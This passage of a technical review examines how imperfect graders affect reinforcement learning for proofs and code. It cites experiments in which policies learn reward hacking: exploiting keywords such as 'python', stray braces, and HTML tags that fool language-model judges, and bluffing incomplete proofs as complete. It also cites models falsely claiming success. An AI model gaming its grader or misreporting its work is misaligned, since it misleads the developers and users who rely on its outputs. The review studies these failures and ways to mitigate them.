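Inverting every verdict in a group is an unusually mild form of error. It flips the sign of every advantage, so the update points in exactly the wrong direction, but the next correctly graded, similar group cancels it. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average update is 60% of the clean one, because the reversed 20% offsets part of the correct 80%.

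A grading error on one attempt also changes the advantages of the other attempts in its group. Suppose a group contains two valid proofs and two flawed ones. A perfect grader gives each valid proof an advantage of +1 and each flawed one −1. If a grader rejects one of the valid proofs by chance, the other valid proof gets +1.73 and the remaining three attempts get −0.58. The update then discourages the rejected valid proof as strongly as the flawed ones, and reinforces the accepted one more strongly than it would have without the error.

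Plesner and colleagues compared different patterns of error at the same 10% rate. The table gives the best scores up to a common point in training for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

| What they inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all 16 attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for all 16 attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for individual attempts | 0.864 | 0.866 |
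| Individual test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors on individual attempts or tests lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

A proof grader usually reads each attempt separately, so its chance errors should fall on individual attempts, which is the more harmful pattern. The headline tolerance of 20% is therefore too optimistic. A mistake in a marking scheme can affect all 16 attempts at once, but it will also recur the next time that problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

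### Is a false acceptance worse than a false rejection?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether random false acceptances and random false rejections do equal damage. Equal damage might be expected, because J falls by the same amount whichever error rate rises. One experiment seems able to settle the question but can't.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B once with each of 25 combinations of the two error rates, each between 5% and 50%. For each group of attempts, they decided at random whether to apply false rejections to the whole group and, separately, whether to apply false acceptances. If they applied only false rejections, every attempt failed, and if they applied only false acceptances, every attempt passed. In both cases the rewards were identical, so every advantage was zero and the policy learned nothing from the group. If they applied both, every result was inverted.

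Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially the same, as Plesner and colleagues themselves warn. With rates of 5% and 50%, for instance, 47.5% of groups keep their correct advantages, 2.5% have them reversed and 50% teach nothing, whichever rate belongs to which error. The scores still differed:

| The two error rates | False acceptance has the higher rate | False rejection has the higher rate |
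|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 0.878 | 0.896 |
| 15% and 50% | 0.886 | 0.860 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.864 | 0.888 |

The differences in this design can only be due to chance, and they reach 2.6 points. Someone who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that false acceptances are worse. This is a reason to be cautious about other single-run comparisons, because many reported effects are no larger.

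Experiments that add errors to individual attempts can separate the effects of false acceptances and false rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4 across six benchmarks after clean GRPO training, 47.8 with 10% random false rejections, and 46.8 with 10% random false acceptances. Each figure is the mean of three runs. False acceptances also lowered scores more than false rejections at a rate of 5%, and when the researchers used their own training method instead of GRPO. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, the score was likewise lower with the grader that made more false acceptances (14.6) than with the one that made more false rejections (16.0).

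Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, added both kinds of error to the rewards, and found that accuracy fell faster with false rejections than with false acceptances. They also varied the number of attempts per problem to see whether more computing power would make up for a worse checker. Adding attempts helped less and less, and did not fully close the gap in accuracy. They present this as evidence against the theory that noise affects only the speed of learning. The experiment does not test that theory directly, because the theory is about what happens as training continues, and more attempts per problem are not the same as more training.

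One possible reason for the disagreement is problem difficulty. The learning signal is J ÷ σ, and σ depends on how many attempts the grader accepts. On a problem where 15% of attempts are valid, a grader with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 gives a signal about a quarter weaker than one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, although both have a J of 0.3. Where 85% are valid, the second grader gives the weaker signal. GSM8K problems are easy enough that false rejections may have weakened the signal more than false acceptances for much of the models' training. On research-level proofs, false acceptances would weaken it more.

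Even if random false rejections do more harm than random false acceptances on GSM8K, the reverse may be true for systematic errors. A policy can learn to repeat a flaw that the grader passes, but it can often avoid systematic false rejections by writing valid proofs in a form the grader accepts.

### Two ways to correct the reward

A developer who knows the error rates can estimate the true reward from the verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for doing this. Both assume that a + b is less than 1, which means that J is positive.

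Their backward correction inverts the formula for the expected reward, with the verdict counting as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If a grader accepts 10% of flawed proofs (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of valid ones (b = 0.2), the corrected reward is 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted proof and −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. Valid proofs, which pass 80% of the time, then receive an average reward of 1, and flawed proofs, which pass 10% of the time, receive an average of 0. These averages match the rewards an error-free grader would give, although no individual proof receives exactly 1 or 0.

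The correction requires the developer to know both error rates, and dividing by J amplifies random noise as well as signal. With a J of 0.1, the gap between an acceptance and a rejection would be 10 instead of 1, so one lucky verdict could dominate an update.

The forward correction requires only the false-rejection rate, b. It leaves the reward unchanged and weights each attempt in the update by b if the grader accepted it and by b − 1 if the grader rejected it. With b = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The table shows why this works on average.

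| Method | Accepted | Rejected | Average for valid proofs | Average for flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward correction | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

Under the forward correction, the average training signal is zero for valid proofs and −J for flawed ones. This still moves the policy in the right direction, because making flawed proofs less likely makes valid ones more likely. The signals for acceptance and rejection always differ by 1, however small J is, so the forward correction doesn't magnify random noise as the backward method does.

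### Why ordinary GRPO cancels the correction

Neither correction has any effect if a developer applies it before GRPO computes the advantages. Suppose the grader accepts three proofs of a problem and rejects one. The uncorrected rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantages are +0.58 for the accepted proofs and −1.73 for the rejected one. The backward correction changes the rewards to 1.29, 1.29, 1.29 and −0.14, with an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73.

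The same thing happens in any group, because the correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the first constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the second. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected rewards in the update in place of the advantages.

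Both corrections give one fixed value to every acceptance and another to every rejection, so they contain no information about which verdicts were wrong. They change how strongly the update responds to each verdict. For example, a group in which every attempt fails has no effect in ordinary GRPO, but the forward correction gives each of those attempts a weight of −0.8. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an improvement over ordinary GRPO could come from such changes as well as from a good estimate of the error rates.

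### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues first added random errors to the rewards for mathematics problems with checkable final answers, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones. Both corrections gave better results than uncorrected training and nearly matched training without the added errors. The forward correction was more stable at higher error rates.

They then studied the natural errors of a rule-based answer checker, which mostly rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. They used TinyV, a small language model, to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers, and used the results to keep a running estimate of the false-rejection rate for the forward correction. For comparison, they also trained some models with a language model as the only judge, and others with TinyV's rechecks used only to overturn rejections. The table gives average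 accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Language-model judge | Rules, some rejections overturned | Rules, forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

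The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the uncorrected rules. Using TinyV to overturn rejections did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also overturned correct rejections. The language-model judge did worst of the trained versions in every row, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

A further test dropped the assumption of constant error rates. The false-acceptance rate stayed at 20%, but the false-rejection rate was 5% for answers in low-risk formats and 45% for those in high-risk formats. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's average from 20.3 to 17.6, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. Training with the backward correction raised the average to 31.2, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9. Training with the rule-based checker and no added errors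 gave about the same result, 31.6.

A gain of about 14 points is surprisingly large for methods that add no information about individual verdicts, which suggests that much of the benefit came from bypassing GRPO's normalization. Another test by Cai and colleagues fits this reading. The true false-rejection rate was 20%, but the results hardly changed when they gave the forward correction wrong values between 10% and 30%. This helps a developer who can't measure the rate precisely, but it also implies that most of the benefit didn't come from the estimate. The backward correction was more sensitive to wrong values, and accuracy fell when the assumed error rates were too high.

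### Applying a correction to proofs

The backward correction requires both error rates for the proofs that the policy is currently writing. Measuring them takes expert marks, and the rates can change during training. The forward correction doesn't need the false-acceptance rate in principle, but the accuracy of Cai and colleagues' estimate of the false-rejection rate depends on it, because they count every accepted answer as correct. That is a fair approximation for a strict rule-based checker but a poor one for most proof graders.

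Suppose that 40 of 100 proofs are valid and the grader's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates are both 20%. It wrongly rejects 8 valid proofs and accepts the other 32, along with 12 flawed ones. Even if a perfect second grader identified all 8 wrongly rejected proofs, the method would treat all 44 accepted proofs as valid and estimate a false-rejection rate of 8 out of 52, or about 15%. The estimate falls further as the grader accepts more flawed proofs.

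Grading each proof several times can raise J itself. Suppose a grader has a false-acceptance rate of a = 0.1 and a false-rejection rate of b = 0.2, and its errors are independent from one reading to the next. A majority vote of three readings then lowers a to 0.028 and b to 0.104. This raises J from 0.70 to 0.87 but requires three times as much grading.

On real proofs, repeated readings help much less. Combining ProofGrader's five readings gave only a small gain, which suggests that only a small part of that grader's error is random. A method that deals only with random errors would not remove the rest.

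### When a language model supplies the reward

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the Python tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. This is closer to proof grading than artificially inverting verdicts, because the errors are the model's own. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the best score was 0.704. The policy reached that score early and had fallen to 0.652 by the end of training.

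Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results they saw, but the smaller judge's acceptances were less often right. Plesner and colleagues caution against blaming its false acceptances for the poor outcome, because each judge graded the programs of a different policy, and a judge's acceptances are less often right when the policy writes fewer correct programs. Each judge also had only one training run.

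During the smaller judge's run, its rewards kept rising while the policy's true performance fell. Random errors at constant rates can't produce that pattern when J is positive, because the average reward is then a + J × success rate, which rises and falls with the success rate. Part of the divergence could have come from measuring the judge's rewards on training problems and the true performance on held-out ones. Any remaining divergence must have come from changes in the judge's error rates during training, which would happen if the policy was learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepted.

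## How does a lenient grader teach a model to bluff?

A bluff is a flawed or incomplete proof that the policy presents as complete, with or without anything like intent. A lenient grader encourages bluffs because GRPO reinforces whatever passes, so a rare flaw that usually passes can become common.

Suppose that 5% of flawed proofs have some persuasive feature, such as a confident summary in place of the hardest step. The grader passes 80% of these proofs but only 1% of the other flawed ones. Out of 1,000 flawed proofs, it passes 40 of the 50 with the feature and about 10 of the other 950. The false-acceptance rate is only about 5%, but four in five of the flawed proofs that earn a reward have the feature. Once training has spread the feature to 90% of flawed proofs, the grader passes about 72% of them.

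In the simplest model of selection, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of proof by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose 10% of attempts at a problem are valid, 4.5% are persuasive bluffs and the rest have other flaws. If the grader passes 80% of both valid proofs and bluffs, the two kinds grow at the same rate while the others die out. Their ratio stays at 10 to 4.5, so training ends with 69% valid proofs and 31% bluffs, and J falls from 0.75 to 0.

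Small changes to these numbers alter the outcome. If bluffs pass 90% of the time, they eventually replace valid proofs completely. If they pass 70% of the time, valid proofs eventually take over, but more slowly than under a perfect grader. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are valid at the start, a grader that accepts 80% of both valid proofs and bluffs leaves the policy producing just 17% valid proofs.

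Real training is messier and more gradual than this, but the model shows how selection among flawed proofs can lower J. The "rate, not fate" result of Rad and colleagues doesn't allow for this effect.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four attempts at each. Because they knew the right answers, they could track the models' true accuracy and the checker's error rates throughout.

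Some of the checkers in the study rejected correct answers because of their format. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or any answer that contained a chosen keyword. The study distinguishes four training outcomes. In ideal training, the checker makes almost no errors and accuracy rises normally. In delayed training, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. On a plateau, accuracy improves and then settles at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

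The table gives the trained models' accuracy, in percent, on 500 new questions.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a formula on its own line | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without one | 85.1 | 84.6 |
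| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the rejected format and kept improving. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A delay can still lower the final score when the training budget is fixed. OLMo finished almost 9 points below its clean run when the checker rejected correct answers that had no displayed formula.

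When the grader accepted near misses, the models' scores plateaued. By about step 50, the false-acceptance rate was almost 1, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward and the models had little to learn from. Part of Qwen's rise to between 64 and 69 could also come from answering less randomly instead of from better arithmetic. Before training, it scored 20.6 when it sampled answers with the randomness used in training, but 53.3 with less randomness.

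Either keyword guaranteed a reward, but their effects were very different. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. When the keyword was "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number instead of doing the calculation, so accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Combining a false-acceptance rule with the rule against one format changed little, which suggests that strictness about form does not make up for leniency about content.

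### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern to explain the difference between keywords. They compute each attempt's advantage from the true answers, then average it over the attempts that contain the pattern.

Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so each correct attempt has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that occurs in both correct attempts and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of +0.33. A positive value means that the pattern tends to accompany good work, and a negative value means bad work.

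They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed a reward. Four examples show the range of results.

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

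Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, because the model used them while still doing much of the work. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", which comes from the question's instructions, the model learned to repeat those instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and training proceeded almost normally.

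That disappearance doesn't fit the simple model of selection. An answer containing "let me verify" always earned a reward, so it should have kept pace with correct answers. The simple model treats each kind of answer as separate, but in a neural network, an update that favors one kind also changes the others. Conditional advantage and starting frequency therefore help predict the outcome but don't determine it exactly.

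Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by allowing them on only one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer errors at the start than the original, yet training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo, so an initial error rate can be misleading. The one-sided checker seems to have pushed the models towards consistent overestimates or underestimates, whereas the original checker's errors were symmetrical and didn't push them either way.

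How consistently the checker accepts a flaw also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the keyword and learned almost normally. A proof grader that passes a flaw only sometimes may therefore do less damage than one that always passes it. But if the model rarely writes valid proofs, a bluff that passes half the time can still be its best source of reward.

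### Which flaw the policy finds

A flaw can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it. Egashira and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen that already followed instructions, and the "python" rule had no effect on it because it never wrote "python". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) bases a forecast on a flaw's exposure, which is the policy's starting rate of producing the flaw, multiplied by the grader's rate of accepting it and the number of attempts per training step. This product is the expected number of rewards for the flaw per step.

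Lyu and colleagues used seven real language-model graders, which compared a policy's answers to mathematics problems with the known whole-number answers. They studied worthless responses that such graders sometimes accept, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim to be correct. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses by itself, so they added them to its fine-tuning examples in different proportions.

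The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to spread had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One grader judged ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was made from (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the less accurate grader in only one. Newer graders can have such weaknesses too. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone brace as a correct answer on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the strings on at most 1.5%.

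Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most attempts fail, the few accepted ones receive large advantages, so each accepted flaw carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. In several runs, a flaw that the grader accepted more often later replaced the first one to spread.

These were planted responses with no mathematical content, and the three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Other researchers have seen exploitation without planting. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on grade-school word problems learned to fool its grader, a small Qwen model, with extra brackets and HTML tags. The grader's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent (a model that acts through software tools) learned to insert increasingly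 complex code into its actions until the grader wrongly passed them. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

Models skip hard steps in proofs before any training on graded proofs, so a policy does not have to discover this bluff by chance, as it would a stray bracket. The exposure of such a fault could be high from the first training step.

### Natural errors that did not spread

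The strongest evidence that amplification isn't inevitable comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. Five others used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the researchers registered their main predictions in advance.

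On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and the researchers ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False acceptances made up about 15% of the rewarded programs, and this share hardly changed during training. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in the share, although the result for one of them does not rule out a moderate increase.

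The researchers examined all 2,821 false acceptances in the main experiment and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others came from faults in the additional tests or a disputed reading of the task. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was a false acceptance, so all the positive reinforcement there went to programs that failed the stricter tests. The original tests made training look more successful than it was, adding 8.4 points to the average reward with no matching gain on new tasks.

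The wrong programs didn't take over, perhaps because a missing test usually rewards a bug in one task, and that bug may not help in the next. On the task responsible for the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single word earned a reward on every question. The untrained models also wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that the tests were failing to catch existing mistakes rather than causing new ones.

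This difference is probably important for proofs. A slip in one calculation is like a bug that a particular test suite misses, but a phrase such as "the remaining cases are similar" is like a keyword, because the policy can use it in almost any proof. A grader that accepts such phrases too readily would teach the policy a habit that it could use on many problems.

### Rising rewards and falling correctness

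*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes when accepted errors increase. If the grader rejects no valid attempts, the share of all attempts that are correct is p × (1 − q), where p is the share of attempts the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted attempts that are flawed. Suppose training raises p from 50% to 90% and q from 30% to 70%. The reward nearly doubles, but the share of correct attempts falls from 35% to 27%.

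Their analysis follows the average update, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For correct attempts (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected attempts (N), let s be the change to the model's parameters that most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. The flawed share of accepted attempts grows when:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The dot product in the first term is positive when the features that distinguish correct attempts from rejected ones are even stronger in accepted errors. In proofs, a tidy structure and a firm conclusion might be such features, because they distinguish finished proofs from abandoned ones and a bluff can have even more of both. The second term is never negative, and if the other quantities stay the same, it increases with q because more of the reward comes from accepted errors.

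The outcome therefore depends on what share of accepted attempts are wrong at the start of training. In a simple simulated task, correctness and reward both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The 15% in the programming experiment is closer to the harmless end of this range, but the settings differ too much for this comparison to explain that result.

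Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, meaning the problems, attempts, rewards and everything that can be calculated from them, cannot in general reveal whether the grader has accepted incorrect attempts. With the same grader, the policy would receive the same rewards in a world where every accepted attempt is correct as in one where some are not, so the records would look the same. Finding the errors requires outside information about correctness.

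They got this information by checking some accepted answers against the truth. Their method makes the errors they found less probable, after removing any part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance rises. If acceptance keeps rising at the same rate and errors become less common, more of the accepted answers must be correct.

In a test of this on a language model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, while the checker looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

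The experiment made cheating unusually easy. Moya and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included as many accepted errors as correct answers, and each question contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. The audits also contained no mistakes, although experts do make mistakes when they read proofs. The method's guarantee also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct attempt, but current proof graders often do.

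Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct work.

### Faults that pass in proofs

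Three kinds of fault are natural candidates for bluffing because a proof can contain them without any line that looks wrong.

The policy can prove the easy parts in detail and then assert the key step, writing that the remaining inequality "follows by a standard argument". If the assertion is true, a grader looking for false statements won't find one there. ProofGrader sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. QED-Nano's human and automated markers disagreed most about a proof that asserted some of its hardest algebra instead of working it out.

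A proof can also omit a case. It might divide both sides of an equation by x − y without considering what happens when x equals y, or check a claim for even numbers and say that odd numbers are similar. To catch the omission, the grader has to work out which cases the proof needed. Models showed a related habit in experiments on logical rules, according to Moya and colleagues' summary of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). The models had to find a general rule that explained some labeled examples, but after training they often listed the label of each example instead. The checker accepted this because it tested only those examples.

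A circular argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Suppose a problem asks whether a sequence converges if each term is twice the previous one minus 1. A careless solver might call the limit L, write L = 2L − 1, and conclude that the sequence converges to 1. The algebra is right, but the argument assumes that a limit exists. If the first term is 2, the sequence begins 2, 3, 5, 9 and grows without bound.

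Kong and colleagues and the ProofBench researchers measured error rates for flawed proofs as a whole, so their results don't show which of these faults passes most often. The evidence that a fault gets past graders is strongest for asserted steps, and it comes from the individual proofs just mentioned. For omitted cases and circular arguments, the main reason to expect the same is that they are hard to notice.

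*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests graders with related planted errors, though its proofs are written in Lean. Some of the flawed proofs include comments that defend the wrong step. Others are long and look sophisticated, with many intermediate results. Both kinds exploit the fact that language-model graders are known to tend to favor detailed explanations, whether or not they are correct.

How strongly GRPO reinforces a bluff depends on the other proofs in its group. On Shao and colleagues' scale, a grader that mistakes a missing key step for an omitted detail gives the proof 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose the other 15 proofs in a group of 16 score 0 and this score is the whole reward. GRPO then gives the bluff an advantage of +3.87, the same as a flawless proof would have received in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.5 and 1. Partial credit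 limits the benefit of a bluff only when the group contains better proofs.

### Does training on graded proofs increase bluffing?

Models bluff before any grader has rewarded them for it. Shao and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When they had their proof writer write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate grader easily found the errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that final-answer rewards encourage models to guess and check, since a guess can earn a reward, unlike giving up. It presents this as a conjecture that would need a training experiment to test.

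It is much less certain that lenient proof grading then makes bluffs more common. To show this, experts would have to read the same policy's proofs at several points in training and count the faults. Shao and colleagues did not track bluffing over training, and QED-Nano's human check covered only the finished model's proofs, so neither can show a trend.

The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to write Lean proofs that learned to produce fake proofs that passed, because gaps in the checking procedure let it add its own commands and definitions. When the developers closed the gaps and resumed training from step 80, the cheating largely disappeared and the share of valid proofs ended higher. However, the model was exploiting weak rules around an exact checker, not a reader's judgment.

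Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. After GRPO training against this model, 43% of the policy's gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased its responses, so much of the apparent improvement depended on wording. Training against a proof grader might cause a similar problem, although a lower score after rephrasing does not necessarily mean that the answer was wrong.

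There is also evidence that imperfect graders can train good models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using graders that varied widely in cost and quality. Models trained with one inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 1 percentage point below those trained with the best grader for each test. Very weak graders still made models worse. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with one of them ended well below its starting score, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own grades also declined.

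Two features of that study limit what it implies for proofs. Other language models scored the results, so a flaw they shared with the training graders could have gone unnoticed. The reward also combined separate verdicts on about a dozen criteria per medical question, so one mistaken verdict usually changed only part of the reward. In contrast, a proof missing one step may be worth nothing, but a grader that overlooks the gap can give it full marks.

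DeepSeekMath-V2 is more direct counter-evidence. It learned from an imperfect language-model grader, and human experts confirmed that it could solve hard olympiad problems, so bluffing clearly did not overwhelm learning. But the developers repeatedly retrained the grader on the policy's new proofs, including ones whose flaws it might miss in a single reading, and they gave part of the reward for honest self-assessment.

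Retraining the grader counters amplification directly, because a bluff that has become common also appears often in the grader's new training data. Retraining then depends on accurate labels. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues labeled proofs automatically by having the grader analyze each one many times and then checking the problems it reported. If no analysis found a genuine problem, they counted the proof as fully correct. In their quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a bluff that every analysis missed would have been labeled a valid proof, and the next grader would have learned to accept it.

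## When does admitting a gap pay better than bluffing?

A policy that cannot finish a proof can either present it as complete or state which step is missing. A lenient grader makes bluffing worthwhile, but how worthwhile depends on the reward for admitting the gap.

Models used to bluff almost every time. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models scored poorly but claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution.

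Those models are now old, and newer ones can report failure accurately in some settings. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests nine recent models on mathematics written in Lean. The models' final reports of success or failure matched an independent check in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten mismatches were false claims of success. This is weak evidence about proofs written in prose, because a model working in Lean can usually run the proof checker to see whether it succeeded.

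Mathematicians have good reason to want a model to admit when it can't solve a problem. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its research agent, Aletheia, can do this and that the ability makes researchers more efficient. InfoQ (2026) quotes Aletheia's developers, who suspect that many mathematicians "would prefer to trade raw problem-solving capability for increased accuracy". But a model in training won't learn this preference unless its reward favors it.

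### Chow's rule for answering or abstaining

The standard analysis of this choice comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that may decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for declining and 0 for a right answer. If the classifier is right with probability q, the average penalty for answering is 1 − q, so it should answer when q is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact value of q, only whether q is above the threshold.

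*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general version, in which the threshold depends on this ratio:

(cost of declining − cost of a right answer) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

The classifier should answer when its chance of being wrong is below this ratio. If the penalty for a wrong answer is no greater than the penalty for declining, the ratio is 1 and the classifier should always answer.

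Pass/fail proof grading usually gives 0 to both a rejected bluff and an admitted gap, and 1 to a bluff that passes. Bluffing therefore scores higher on average whenever the grader's false-acceptance rate is above zero.

Suppose an accepted proof scores 1, an admitted gap scores 0 and a rejected proof gets a penalty of λ. Claiming completeness then has a higher expected score than admitting a gap only if the chance of acceptance is above λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. This is the chance that the grader will accept the proof, whether or not it is valid.

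Demanding more confidence also means withholding more correct answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that each further reduction in errors requires withholding more answers than the one before. With c = 0.05, the most confident answers that a classifier withholds would have been right about 95% of the time.

### When the bluff is the safe option

Under Chow's rule, declining is the safe option. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the reverse case, where a bluff earns a guaranteed reward and an honest answer might earn nothing.

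Their main example is a model that has to judge whether a program contains a bug. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward, b, without a check. The verdict "buggy" must come with an input on which the program fails. It earns r if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. Let p be the share of these attempts that succeed. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. The baseline condition for honesty to survive is therefore:

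pr ÷ b > 1

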